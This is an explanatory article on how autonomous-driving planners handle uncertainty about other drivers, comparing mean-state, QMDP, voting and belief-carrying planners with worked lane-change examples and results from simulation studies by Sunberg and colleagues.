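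Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler introduced it in 2006, showing, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) summarises their result, that estimates of selected options are systematically too high. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove a version for automated driving, where a planner searches for the best manoeuvre using a learned model of traffic. Let J(a) be the predicted value of a manoeuvre, J*(a) its true expected value, and e(a) = J(a) − J*(a) the error. The planner picks â, which has the highest predicted value, while a* is truly the best. Since J(â) is at least J(a*),

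J*(a*) − J*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*).

The loss is therefore at most the error for the chosen manoeuvre minus the error for the best one, e(a*). If the model's estimate for each manoeuvre is right on average, e(a*) averages to zero, because which manoeuvre is truly best does not depend on the model's errors. The estimate for the chosen manoeuvre is then too high, on average, by at least the average loss.

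The mean-state planner's value estimates are not even right on average. The planner overrates the 40 m merge by 0.3λ before it selects a gap, and selecting the gap with the highest estimated value adds to that error.

Selection matters even more for a planner that uses the most likely parameters, as in the study by Sunberg and colleagues, because that estimate can jump at every step. If the highest-weight particle has an aggressiveness of 0.9, the planner will accept a gap of 28.2 m, at which 90% of the drivers in an even belief would exceed the limit.

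### Does replanning repair the error?

Because the planner replans every 0.75 s, it can correct mistakes that show up before the car commits to the lane change. For example, if the follower changes speed behind another vehicle while the automated car is still in its own lane, the filter gains information about the follower's preferred gap, and the next plan uses it.

The follower's reaction to a cut-in comes too late to help the planner choose a gap. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's model, a car changes lanes at 0.67 lanes per second and cannot turn back once it has started. After one time step it is halfway across, and a timid follower's hard braking may be the first sign that they wanted a larger gap. A real car can abort a lane change, but the space it left in its original lane may have closed.

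The planner can still adjust the automated car's speed, which would be enough in this example if done in time. If the car sped up to 30 m/s before moving in, the follower would no longer be closing on it, and even the timid driver would brake at only 2.3 m/s². But speeding up does not lower the penalty that the mean-state planner predicts, which is already zero at 28 m/s.

The knowledge gained from a hard brake may not help with the next lane change, because crossing four lanes takes three changes, usually in front of different drivers, and the filter treats each driver separately. Each new plan is also another chance to accept a gap because of a temporary error in the estimate, and a car that covers its kilometre at 30 m/s makes about 44 plans.

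Simulations suggest that replanning is not enough. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that their mean-state planner was still overconfident and achieved a high success rate at the expense of safety. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) compared four versions of a controller that also replans continually. The certainty-equivalent version was the fastest and had the highest collision rate, 5.6%.

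### A bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, a self-driving car from Google's project (now Waymo) hit a public bus in Mountain View, California. The car had moved to the right side of a wide lane to turn right, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. It stopped, let some vehicles pass, and began to move back towards the centre of the lane.

Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) reports that the car had detected the bus approaching from behind but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. According to Google's accident report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *It had to happen eventually* (2016), the contact came about three seconds after the test driver saw the bus and judged that it would stop or slow. The car was moving at less than 2 mph and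 the bus at about 15 mph, fast enough to cover 20 m in three seconds. Nobody was hurt.

The collision shows that another driver may not yield as expected, and why a quick correction may come too late. Chris Urmson, who led the project, told the Associated Press that the car had started to pull out and "there was some momentum involved" (Pritchard, 2016, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*). Urmson accepted some responsibility but called the question of fault "not black and white".

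The published accounts do not describe how the planner handled uncertainty. It may have used a single prediction, or it may have assigned a small probability to the bus carrying on and accepted the risk. An averaging planner can make the second mistake. With the invented chances of success from the lane-change example and a safety weight of 8, it would go ahead if it put the chance of the other driver not yielding below 3.75%.

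After reviewing the incident and thousands of variations of it in simulation, Google changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. That suggests the predicted probabilities were wrong, which is a separate problem from planning with one estimate, though a planner can have both.

### Would a pessimistic estimate do?

A simple fix would be to plan as if every driver were timid. This works in the 40 m example, because the planner would refuse any gap under 45.3 m and no driver in the population would exceed the limit.

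However, it works only because one number sets all the parameters there. If they are independent, the worst driver to cut in on has the timid driver's desired speed, preferred gap and comfortable braking rate, but the aggressive driver's maximum acceleration of 2.0 m/s², which in the IDM also scales how strongly a driver brakes when the gap is too short. At 45.3 m, this driver would brake at 7.8 m/s², close to the simulation's physical limit of 8 m/s². The gap would have to be 66.5 m to clear this driver too. Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulate only 50 m of road behind the automated car, so a planner that required this margin would never move in ahead of a visible follower closing at 2 m/s.

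Which type of driver is worst also depends on the manoeuvre. When another car might cut in ahead of the automated car, the aggressive type is worst. Under MOBIL, an aggressive driver will change lanes even if the car behind has to brake at up to 3 m/s², while a timid driver's limit is 1 m/s². A planner that assumed everyone was timid would merge cautiously but underestimate the risk of other cars cutting in. The bus example is similar, because the danger was a driver who did not slow down at all.

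Even in a merge, an aggressive driver can be the worse one to pull in front of if drivers do more than follow the car ahead. In a simulation in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an aggressive driver sped up to close the gap half a second after the automated car showed its intention to merge. The automated car let that driver pass and merged ahead of a more conservative one further back. When all the drivers on the main road were aggressive, the automated car kept slowing down until it found a way in.

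A planner could instead ignore driver types and plan for the worst physically possible behaviour. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) presents this as a way to avoid predicting behaviour. In its worst case for a freeway merge, the car behind accelerates until its driver realises that the automated car is merging, and only then brakes. This covers both drivers who close the gap and drivers who are slow to react. But every merge then needs enough room for the worst driver, however unlikely that driver is.

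How pessimistic the estimate should be depends on the safety weight. At a weight of 0.5, the 40 m merge was worth 0.75 on average and waiting was worth 0.60, so a planner that treated every driver as timid would lose 0.15 by refusing the gap. At a weight of 8, refusing it is clearly right. An engineer could tune the estimate's pessimism, but would have to retune it for each safety weight, manoeuvre and belief width.

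## QMDP: averaging the value of each action over the belief

A planner does not have to settle on one estimate of the other driver, optimistic or pessimistic. QMDP averages the value of each action over the whole belief instead. Its rule is

action = the a that maximises E[Q_MDP(s, a)],

where the average runs over the states s in the belief, and Q_MDP is again the action value when the planner knows the full state. The mean-state planner maximises Q_MDP(E[s], a), so it applies the braking limit only to the average driver, while QMDP applies it to each driver before averaging.

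Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed the method under the name QMDP in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). A year earlier, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman had already presented the rule as a simple way to act on a belief. They describe it as acting as if the uncertainty will last for one more step and then vanish, and they mention a similar approach by Chrisman from 1992.

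Averaging values also avoids a problem with the mean-state planner, whose prediction depends on how the engineer parameterizes the driver model. In the earlier cut-in, averaging the inverse time gap instead of the time gap changed the mean driver's braking from 3.4 to 2.7 m/s². QMDP doesn't have this problem because it evaluates the 1.0 s driver and the 2.0 s driver separately, and they are the same two drivers under either parameterization.

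### Value iteration for small problems

If there are few states, a computer can calculate Q_MDP for all of them in advance by value iteration. The method starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats the update

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)]

until the values stop changing. R is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, and T(s, a, s′) the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. The expression inside the brackets is then Q_MDP(s, a).

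*Acting Optimally* contains an example small enough to solve by hand. A robot moves left or right along a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. Cell 2 is the goal. Any action there earns a reward of 1 and moves the robot to one of the other three cells at random. The robot can tell whether it is at the goal, but not which of the other cells it is in.

With γ = 0.9, the first update gives the goal cell a value of 1, the second gives its neighbours 0.9, and the third gives cell 0 a value of 0.81. The values keep rising because the robot can return to the goal again and again, and they settle at 3.73, 4.15, 4.61 and 4.15. The action values outside the goal are:

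| Cell | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.36 | 3.73 |
| 1 | 3.36 | 4.15 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 3.73 |

Just after leaving the goal, the robot is equally likely to be in any of these cells. Going right is worth 3.87 on average and going left 3.62, so QMDP goes right. If that does not reach the goal, the robot is in cell 1 or cell 3 with equal probability. Going right is then worth 3.94 on average and going left 3.75, so it goes right again. If it is still not at the goal, it can only be in cell 3, and it goes left. This matches the optimal pattern the paper gives for this corridor.

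*Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (Bowyer, 2021) summarises the experiments in the 1995 paper. On small problems, QMDP performed consistently well and was the fastest method, although a nearly exact method scored slightly higher. On two larger navigation problems, with 57 and 89 states, none of the methods did well.

### Drawing drivers in a tree search

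The lane-change problem has too many states to store their values in a table. Even if each of a driver's eight hidden parameters could take only two values, one driver would have 256 possible parameter sets, and nine drivers would have about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, before counting positions or speeds.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore estimate the QMDP values with the same kind of Monte Carlo tree search that their mean-state planner uses, but each simulation begins by drawing one complete set of parameters for every nearby driver from the particles in the filter. The simulation keeps those parameters to the end and redraws only the random noise in each driver's acceleration at each step. When it ends, the search adds up the rewards and penalties and updates the average value of each action taken along the way.

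After 1,000 simulations, the average for each first action approximates E[Q_MDP(s, a)]. A driver who is timid in 30% of the particles is timid in about 30% of the simulations, and the penalties from those simulations lower the average for merging.

The average can be fairly rough because the method limits how many different outcomes it explores after each action so that it can search deeper. Usually, an action tried N times can have about k·N^α outcomes. The study sets k = 4.5 and α = 0.1, which allows about seven outcomes after 100 tries and eight after 500. If this limit applies to the first action, the estimated value of a merge depends on only seven or eight sampled sets of drivers. When 30% of plausible drivers would brake hard, there is an 8% chance that none of seven samples contains one, and the planner then estimates no risk in the merge, as the mean-state planner always does.

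### How much computation QMDP saves

An exact POMDP solution has to plan for every observation the car might make, what it would do next, and so on. It represents the value of a belief by a set of vectors, each listing the value of one plan in every state. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the worst-case growth of this set as

number of vectors with t steps left = |A| × (number with t − 1 steps left)^|Ω|,

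where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of possible observations. With three actions and two observations, the set grows from 3 vectors to 27, then 2,187, then over 14 million at the fourth step. Discarding useless vectors helps, but Lauri and colleagues still recommend exact methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states. QMDP needs one vector per action, so three in this case, however far ahead it plans.

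*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) compares how much computation each update takes. The computation grows with |A| × |S|² for QMDP, as it does when the state is known, but exponentially with the number of observations for exact methods. Here |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states.

QMDP saves less computation when both planners use tree search. Sunberg and Kochenderfer list a single budget of 1,000 simulations per step. POMCPOW, their approximation of the full POMDP solution, does more work in each simulation because it builds a weighted collection of particles at the points in the tree where the car would receive new observations, while QMDP uses particles only at the start.

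QMDP assumes that the uncertainty will soon end, so it never underestimates the value of the best possible policy, provided that its known-state values are exact. Ross and colleagues use it as a quick upper bound that lets a more thorough search skip unpromising branches. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) still tests QMDP as one of its rules for guiding a search over beliefs.

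### The 40 m merge with averaged values

In the earlier 40 m merge, with the belief spread evenly over aggressiveness, 30% of the possible drivers would brake hard enough to incur the penalty. Suppose that merging is sure to get the car to the left lane, and that waiting for a larger gap is worth 0.8 and carries no risk of an unsafe event. The 0.8 is an invented value that accounts for the chance that the car runs out of road.

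The mean-state planner assigns merging a value of 1, because the average driver stays under the limit. QMDP assigns it a value of 1 − 0.30λ, where λ is the safety weight. Merging and waiting have equal value under QMDP when 0.30λ = 0.2, so QMDP switches from merging to waiting at λ ≈ 0.67, while the mean-state planner merges at every safety weight.

The same calculation works for other gaps. QMDP accepts a gap if the share of drivers who would brake too hard is at most 0.2/λ, which gives the following limits for the five safety weights in the lane-change study:

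| Safety weight λ | Largest share QMDP accepts | Smallest gap, QMDP (m) | Smallest gap, mean state (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 10% | 43.6 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 5% | 44.4 | 36.4 |
| 8 | 2.5% | 44.8 | 36.4 |

With QMDP, raising the safety weight widens the gap, as an engineer would expect, up to 45.3 m. At that gap, even the timid driver stays under the limit, and more room would not make anyone safer.

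QMDP's choice also depends on how wide the belief is. For example, three beliefs can have the same mean aggressiveness of 0.5 but different ranges. If the belief covers only 0.4 to 0.6, no driver in it would brake too hard at 40 m. If it covers 0.2 to 0.8, 17% would, and if it covers 0 to 1, 30% would. At λ = 2, merging is worth 1.00, 0.67 and 0.40 respectively, so QMDP merges only with the narrowest belief. The mean-state planner gives merging the same value under all three beliefs and merges every time.

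Averaging makes QMDP's caution selective. When the car stays in its lane with plenty of room around it, every plausible driver behind it does much the same thing, so averaging changes little. In this example, QMDP merges into a 46 m gap even with a safety weight of 8. A planner that treats everyone as timid would refuse the 40 m gap however long it had watched the follower, while QMDP accepts it once the filter has ruled out a timid driver.

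QMDP can even be less cautious than the mean-state planner. In the earlier 36 m example, the mean-state planner waited because the mean driver was just over the limit. QMDP would merge, because merging has the higher value when averaged over the possible drivers.

### Other rules that use the belief

Planners can use a belief in several ways that sound similar to QMDP but lead to different decisions. In the earlier example of the 40 m merge at λ = 2, where waiting is worth 0.8, the filter this time gives 70% to the normal driver, who would brake at 3.2 m/s², and 30% to the timid one, who would brake at 5.0 m/s². Later, the filter gives 100% to the normal driver.

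| Planner | 70% normal, 30% timid | Certainly normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean state | merges | merges |
| Most likely state | merges | merges |
| Voting | merges | merges |
| No-learning | waits | waits |
| QMDP | waits | merges |

The most-likely-state rule takes the best action for the most probable state. Here it plans for the normal driver and ignores the other 30% of the probability.

Voting uses the whole belief. It finds the best action in each state and adds up the probabilities of the states that favour each action:

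votes for a = Σ b(s) · [1 if a is the best action in s, otherwise 0].

Merging is best with the normal driver and waiting is best with the timid one, so merging wins a vote weighted by the belief, 70% to 30%. But the vote does not account for how much better one action is than the other. Merging is only 0.2 better than waiting if the driver is normal, and 1.8 worse if the driver is timid. QMDP averages the values, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 for merging and 0.8 for waiting. Raising λ to 8 would lower the value of merging to −1.4 but leave the vote unchanged.

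Voting also cannot choose a reasonable compromise if that action is never the best one when the state is known. The tiger problem, a standard test in this field, is an example. One of two doors hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening has a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Nobody who knew where the tiger was would listen, so listening never gets a vote. After one sound from the left, the voting rule and the most-likely-state rule both open the right-hand door, with a 15% chance of meeting the tiger.

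For QMDP, opening that door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, compared with −1 for listening. The value of later rounds is the same either way and cancels out. QMDP therefore listens again and opens a door only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 90%, which takes two sounds from the same side. The optimal policy in *Acting Optimally*, for a version of the problem with the same hearing accuracy, also waits for two. QMDP listens because opening a door has a lower expected value, and its calculation ignores the benefit of the information it gains.

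Some of these rules can outperform QMDP. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien compared a range of them in simulation and on a real robot in *Acting Uncertainty* (1996). According to Bowyer, the simulations covered four versions of an office, with 250 trials of up to 300 steps. The robot earned a reward of 1 for correctly declaring that it had reached its goal, and 0 otherwise. The most-likely-state rule was the most robust, while voting and QMDP did badly when the robot started with no information about its location. A wrong guess in that task only wastes time, so QMDP's caution has little benefit there, whereas a wrong guess in a lane change incurs the penalty λ.

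### Why redrawing the driver makes a planner too cautious

The no-learning planner, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the naive MDP, also averages over drivers. It draws them from the whole population and replaces them at every step, whereas QMDP draws them from the filter's belief and keeps each one for the whole simulation. An engineer could unintentionally build a no-learning planner by fitting a single stochastic traffic model to data from all drivers, with only positions and speeds as the state.

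When the car has just met a driver, both planners estimate a 30% risk for the 40 m merge. After the filter identifies the driver as normal, QMDP estimates no risk, while the no-learning planner still estimates 30%.

Redrawing the driver at every step also counts the same risk repeatedly. Suppose the car spends five steps in a position where 10% of drivers would brake hard. If the driver stays the same, the chance of a hard brake is 10%, but if a new driver is drawn at every step, the chance of at least one hard brake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

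The effect on the whole trip is larger, because the car needs three lane changes. At λ = 2, a 40 m merge has an expected penalty of 0.6, so three merges have a total expected penalty of 1.8, more than the reward of 1 for reaching the left lane. Unless it expects larger gaps, the no-learning planner calculates that it does better by staying in the right lane. Each QMDP simulation treats the drivers as known after the first step, so for the later lane changes it can choose to merge in front of drivers who will not mind. This is too optimistic, but it keeps the car moving toward the left lane. In the lane-change study, the no-learning planner was safe but failed to reach the left lane in more than 80% of runs.

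Redrawing exaggerates some risks but could make the planner underestimate others, such as problems that build up slowly behind a consistently timid driver. In the no-learning planner's simulations, driving style averages out over time just as momentary noise does, so over a long manoeuvre the simulated drivers all behave much like the average one.

### Early use in driving

*A Point-based MDP for Robust Single-Lane Autonomous Driving Behavior under Uncertainties* (Wei, Dolan and colleagues, 2011) applies QMDP to a car driving in a single lane. The planner accounts for sensor noise, sensor limits, and uncertainty about how surrounding vehicles will behave. In simulation, the car drove more or less conservatively depending on its confidence in its perception, the same effect that wide and narrow beliefs had in the 40 m merge. Road tests indicated that the method helped the car avoid potentially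 unsafe situations, and the results suggest that it coped better with limited sensing and occasional sensor failures.

A car in a single lane does not have to choose a gap to merge into, so these tests do not show whether averaging leads to better merges. Since then, researchers have more often used planners that carry the belief into future steps. The survey by Lauri and colleagues lists one driving application of QMDP and six of DESPOT, a tree search that carries the belief forward in this way.

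## Safety against efficiency in the lane-change experiments

The four-lane freeway task can show whether averaging over drivers leads to better merges, because the car has to find three gaps within a kilometre. Two simulation studies ran a range of planners on this task thousands of times. Comparing the results takes some care, because an engineer can make almost any planner safer by making it drive more cautiously.

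### Comparing planners without fixing the safety weight

Suppose that planner A reaches the left lane in 90% of trips and causes an unsafe event in 30%, while planner B reaches it in 80% and causes one in 15%. If the score is the success rate minus λ times the unsafe rate, A scores higher when λ is below about 0.67, and B when it is above. A and B could be the same planning method run with two different safety weights.

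Sunberg and Kochenderfer avoid choosing a single weight on safety by running each planner at several weights. Each weight gives one point on a graph of the share of trips that succeed against the share with at least one unsafe event, and straight lines join a planner's points into a curve. If one planner's curve lies on the better side of another's along most or all of its length, that planner is better for nearly any value placed on safety.

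Each curve approximates a Pareto front, the set of results where neither safety nor success can improve without making the other worse. The weight λ determines where on the front a planner ends up. At λ = 2, an ideal planner accepts one more unsafe event per hundred trips only if it gains at least two more successes. The required gain is eight successes at λ = 8 and half a success at λ = 0.5.

Raising the weight can never make an ideal planner less safe. Let S be the success rate and U the expected number of unsafe events per trip, ignoring discounting. If policy 1 is best at weight λ₁, and policy 2 is best at a larger weight λ₂, then

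S₁ − λ₁U₁ ≥ S₂ − λ₁U₂

S₂ − λ₂U₂ ≥ S₁ − λ₂U₁.

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(U₁ − U₂) ≥ 0, so U₂ cannot be larger than U₁.

An ideal planner's curve also cannot have a dent. If a car chose between two policies by tossing a coin before each trip, its average results would fall on the straight line between theirs. A policy whose results fall on the worse side of that line scores worse than the coin toss at every weight. The true front may contain such results, but sweeping λ will never find them.

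### The 2017 study: time against hard brakes

In the earlier study, by Sunberg and colleagues, the car has no distance limit, so an over-cautious planner is slow but does not fail. The car earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the left lane and loses λ for every car that brakes harder than 4 m/s² in a step. The two measures are the average time to reach the left lane and the average number of hard brakes by any vehicle per trip. λ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with 500 simulations for each.

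The study compares four planners. One assumes that every driver is normal, and another uses the most likely parameters from a particle filter. The third, POMCP, is a tree search that starts each simulation with a set of drivers sampled from the belief. The fourth, an omniscient planner, knows every driver's true parameters. It could not be built in practice, but it gives an approximate upper limit on how much knowing the drivers' parameters can improve performance.

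That limit is high. When the eight parameters are independent of each other, the omniscient planner needs 9.0 s less than the normal-driver planner to reach the left lane at the same rate of hard braking, a saving of 50%. At the same average time, it causes 0.40 fewer hard brakes per trip, also 50%. These differences imply the following approximate values:

| Comparison | Normal-driver planner | Omniscient planner |
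|---|---|---|
| Time to the left lane, at 0.5 hard brakes per trip | 18 s | 9 s |
| Hard brakes per trip, at an average time of 10 s | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Even a planner with perfect knowledge of the drivers has to trade safety against efficiency. On these figures, cutting the omniscient planner's time from 10 s to 9 s adds about 0.1 hard brakes per trip.

The planners that had to infer the parameters performed very differently depending on whether those parameters were independent. When they were, POMCP closed about half of the gap between the normal-driver planner and the omniscient one, while the most-likely planner did little better than the normal-driver planner. When a single number set all eight parameters, both planners closed the gap completely.

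POMCP was also allowed 2,500 simulations per step, against 500 for the most-likely planner, so some of its lead may come from extra computation rather than from using the whole belief. In the later study, every planner was allowed 1,000.

### The 2020 study: success against unsafe trips

Sunberg and Kochenderfer added the distance limit of 1,000 m, so a trip succeeds if the car reaches the left lane within that distance and fails otherwise. The three lane changes take about 4.5 s, or 135 m at 30 m/s, which leaves roughly 865 m to wait for gaps.

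The simulator models the road from 50 m behind the automated car to 50 m ahead of it, with at most ten vehicles, including the automated car. Each trip begins with 200 steps (150 s) in which traffic builds up around the car. Whenever the road has fewer than ten vehicles, the simulator draws a new driver from the population and starts their vehicle near the driver's desired speed. The new vehicle appears at the back if it is faster than the automated car and at the front if it is slower, in whichever lane has the most room. If no lane has enough room, the simulator does not add the vehicle.

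Collisions cannot happen in the simulation, because the other drivers follow formulas that always stop them in time and the planner considers only actions that avoid a collision. Sunberg and Kochenderfer excluded collisions because they found no suitable model of how people behave just before a crash. They therefore measure safety by unsafe events, and a trip with one braking event at 4.1 m/s² counts the same as a trip with one at 7.9 m/s².

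All the planners use the same kind of tree search but differ in what they assume about the other drivers. This is the main strength of the design, because a difference between two curves reflects the treatment of uncertainty more than the quality of the search. The planners are the normal-driver planner, the no-learning planner, the mean-state planner, QMDP, the omniscient planner, and POMCPOW, which carries the belief into future steps. Each point on a curve summarises 5,000 simulated trips, so the standard error of any success or unsafe rate is at most 0.7 percentage points. Each planner drives 25,000 trips in each kind of traffic, 5,000 at each of the weights 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

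The normal-driver planner often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe events. The no-learning planner could be very safe, but at every weight it reached the left lane in at most 80% of trips.

The mean-state planner usually did better than both, although it was still over-confident. QMDP did better than the mean-state planner. The omniscient planner matched or beat all the others, as expected.

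POMCPOW matched QMDP or beat it, depending on the traffic. Compared with the planners that do not model what they could learn about each driver, it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations at the same success rate, or raised the success rate by 50% (for example, from 60% to 90%) at the same unsafe rate. Sunberg and Kochenderfer give no such figure for QMDP's lead over the mean-state planner, and that lead varies with the traffic and along the trade-off curve.

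### Kinks in the curves

Some of the curves have a shape that an ideal planner could not produce. The mean-state planner's curve for independent parameters and the normal-driver planner's curve for partly correlated parameters both have a kink at λ = 2, where they double back instead of showing a steady tradeoff between success and safety.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest several reasons why the curves are not convex. The tree search is random and stops after 1,000 simulations, so it may miss the best action. Most of the planners also solve the wrong problem. The mean-state planner, for example, finds a good trade-off for a road full of average drivers, so changing λ may not move its trade-off on the real road in the right direction.

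The graphs also measure safety slightly differently from the reward. The reward subtracts λ for every step with an unsafe event, while the graphs count a trip as unsafe once, however many events it contains. Suppose that at one weight, ten trips in a hundred each contain three unsafe steps, and at a higher weight, twenty trips each contain one. The number of unsafe steps falls from 30 to 20, as raising the weight is meant to achieve, but the unsafe rate on the graph doubles.

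Their most interesting explanation is that a planner with a higher weight waits longer and so meets more traffic. If its model is inaccurate, it cannot predict or avoid some of the hazards it meets. As an invented example, suppose that hard brakes happen at random at a rate of 0.5 per kilometre, and the car needs 400 m to cross the freeway. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. If extra caution lowers the rate to 0.4 per kilometre but stretches the crossing to 700 m, the chance rises to 1 − e^(−0.28), or 24%, so more trips are unsafe.

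To check this, Sunberg and Kochenderfer plotted hard brakes per kilometre instead of unsafe trips. This rate fell as λ rose at both kinks, which fits the explanation well, although the other causes may also contribute.

The kinks matter when tuning such a car, because a higher weight makes a mean-state planner avoid only the risks it predicts. The trip can get longer while the gaps stay just as small.

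### How correlation decides the ranking

The planners' ranking depends on whether a driver's hidden habits can be inferred from the visible ones. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested three kinds of traffic. In one, the eight driver parameters are independent, so a fast driver may want a short gap or a long one. In another, a single number, aggressiveness, sets all eight. The third lies between them, with a correlation of 0.75.

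To generate a driver for this middle case, the simulator uses a Gaussian copula, drawing eight normally distributed random numbers, one for each parameter, with a correlation of ρ = 0.75 between every pair. Each number's percentile then sets how far the parameter lies between its timid and aggressive values. For example, the time gap runs from 2.0 s for timid drivers to 1.0 s for aggressive ones, so the 20th percentile gives 1.8 s. Each parameter on its own is spread evenly over its range whatever the correlation, so the three kinds of traffic differ only in which combinations of values occur.

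An example shows how the correlation affects a planner's belief. The filter has identified a driver's desired speed as 30 m/s, about a fifth of the way from timid to aggressive, and has no other information about the driver. The planner is evaluating a lane change that would put the automated car 30 m ahead of this driver, with both cars at 30 m/s. For simplicity, only the time gap is uncertain, and the other parameters take their normal values.

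| Correlation | Middle 80% of plausible time gaps (s) | Mean time gap (s) | Braking of the mean driver (m/s²) | Chance of braking harder than 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 1.50 | 3.4 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 1.4 to 1.9 | 1.70 | 4.4 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 4.9 | 100% |

With independent parameters, the mean-state planner predicts no penalty, although more than a third of plausible drivers would brake too hard. QMDP includes those drivers in its average. With full correlation, the belief contains a single driver, so QMDP and the mean-state planner compute the same value. At a correlation of 0.75, the belief is still fairly wide, but it has shifted enough that the mean driver and most plausible drivers fall on the same side of the limit. Both planners then estimate a serious risk from merging, and for most weights both would wait.

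Correlation between driver parameters also improves efficiency. Under full correlation, a driver who cruises at 36 m/s would have a time gap of about 1.26 s, so a planner could safely accept a smaller gap in front of them. With independent parameters, the planner cannot distinguish this driver from an equally fast one who prefers a two-second gap. The simulation probably strengthens the effect because new vehicles appear behind the automated car only if they are faster than it is. Followers therefore tend to be drivers with high desired speeds, who in fully correlated traffic are also the most tolerant of cut-ins.

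The results follow this pattern:

| Correlation | Ranking of the planners that infer driver parameters | Distance to the omniscient planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | POMCPOW well ahead of QMDP, QMDP well ahead of mean state | Large for all three |
| 0.75 | Between the other two cases | Between the other two cases |
| 1 | No significant difference | Almost none |

Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested intermediate correlations, and the planners that use the whole belief came steadily closer to the omniscient planner as the correlation rose. A filter and a single estimate are enough with full correlation, but with no correlation a planner gains a good deal from averaging over the belief and a good deal more from carrying the belief forward. Even then, it falls well short of the omniscient planner.

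The mean-state planner used a one-parameter filter in all traffic, but in the independent and partly correlated traffic, QMDP used a filter that estimated all eight parameters. The gap between their curves in independent traffic therefore reflects both averaging and the difference in filters. The mean-state planner did worse with the eight-parameter filter, so QMDP's lead would have been larger if both planners had used it.

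Another way to isolate the effect of averaging would be to test QMDP with the one-parameter filter. The tests with a wrong correlation model come close to this, and in them QMDP planners that assumed full correlation did not fail abruptly when there was none. Together with the choice of filter for the mean-state planner, this suggests that a simple filter does limited harm and that most of QMDP's advantage in independent traffic comes from averaging.

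### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies' conclusions look contradictory. Sunberg and colleagues conclude that more advanced planning methods offer a large benefit when hidden parameters are highly correlated with easily measured quantities, and less when they are not. Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that a simple method such as the mean-state planner is nearly optimal when the correlation is strong, and that more advanced planners are needed when it is weak.

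This is because the two papers use "more advanced" for different planners. In the 2017 paper, the term covers every planner that infers driver parameters, including the most-likely planner, and these are compared with a planner that assumes everyone is normal. Inference helps most when observing a driver's speed reveals everything else about the driver. The 2020 paper compares planners that all infer the parameters, and the more advanced ones also take the remaining uncertainty into account when planning. Doing so helps most when a lot of uncertainty remains.

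In the 2017 results, too, POMCP's lead over the most-likely planner was largest when the parameters were independent and vanished when they were fully correlated. The gap between the normal-driver planner and the omniscient planner shrank only slightly as the correlation rose. Knowing the drivers' parameters therefore helps about equally in all three kinds of traffic, and the correlation mainly determines how much of that benefit a planner can gain by observing the drivers.

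In the 2017 study, POMCP was meant to approximate a solution to the full POMDP. But Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) later showed, in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, that this version of POMCP ends up with a QMDP policy when observations are continuous, as the speeds of other cars are. Two simulations almost never produce exactly the same speeds, so each point in the search tree after the first step contains just one set of drivers, and the search plans from there as if it knew them.

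They proved this for a slightly modified version of the algorithm. After n simulations that look d steps ahead, the error in its estimate of the QMDP value is at most

C / n^(1/(10d − 7)),

where C is a constant. The guarantee is extremely slow. For the 20 steps of the lane-change study the exponent is 1/193, so 2,500 simulations shrink the bound by only about 4%. The theorem establishes where the algorithm is heading, and the evidence that it behaves much like QMDP at practical budgets comes from the paper's simulations of other problems.

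So the 2017 study in effect compared a single estimate with an approximation to QMDP, and tested no planner that carries the belief forward. Such a planner might have closed some of the half of the gap that POMCP left open in independent traffic. In *Efficiency and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles through Planning with Uncertainty*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, Sunberg describes the results as bringing safety and efficiency nearly up to the omniscient bound. That description fits the results for correlated traffic but overstates those for independent parameters.

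The two studies also treat partly correlated traffic differently. In the 2017 study, both learning planners used the one-parameter filter, which assumes perfect correlation, and still recovered most of the loss from not knowing how the drivers behave. In the 2020 study, QMDP and POMCPOW estimated all eight parameters. The 2017 finding that a correlation of 0.75 is nearly as good as 1 is more encouraging because the planners used an incorrect model of the traffic.

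### How correlated real drivers are

If real drivers resembled the fully correlated traffic, an engineer could use the mean-state planner and skip averaging over the belief. Sunberg and colleagues ended their study by calling for measurements of how closely real drivers match this traffic. The evidence since then is mixed, and most of it does not support describing a driver with a single aggressiveness number.

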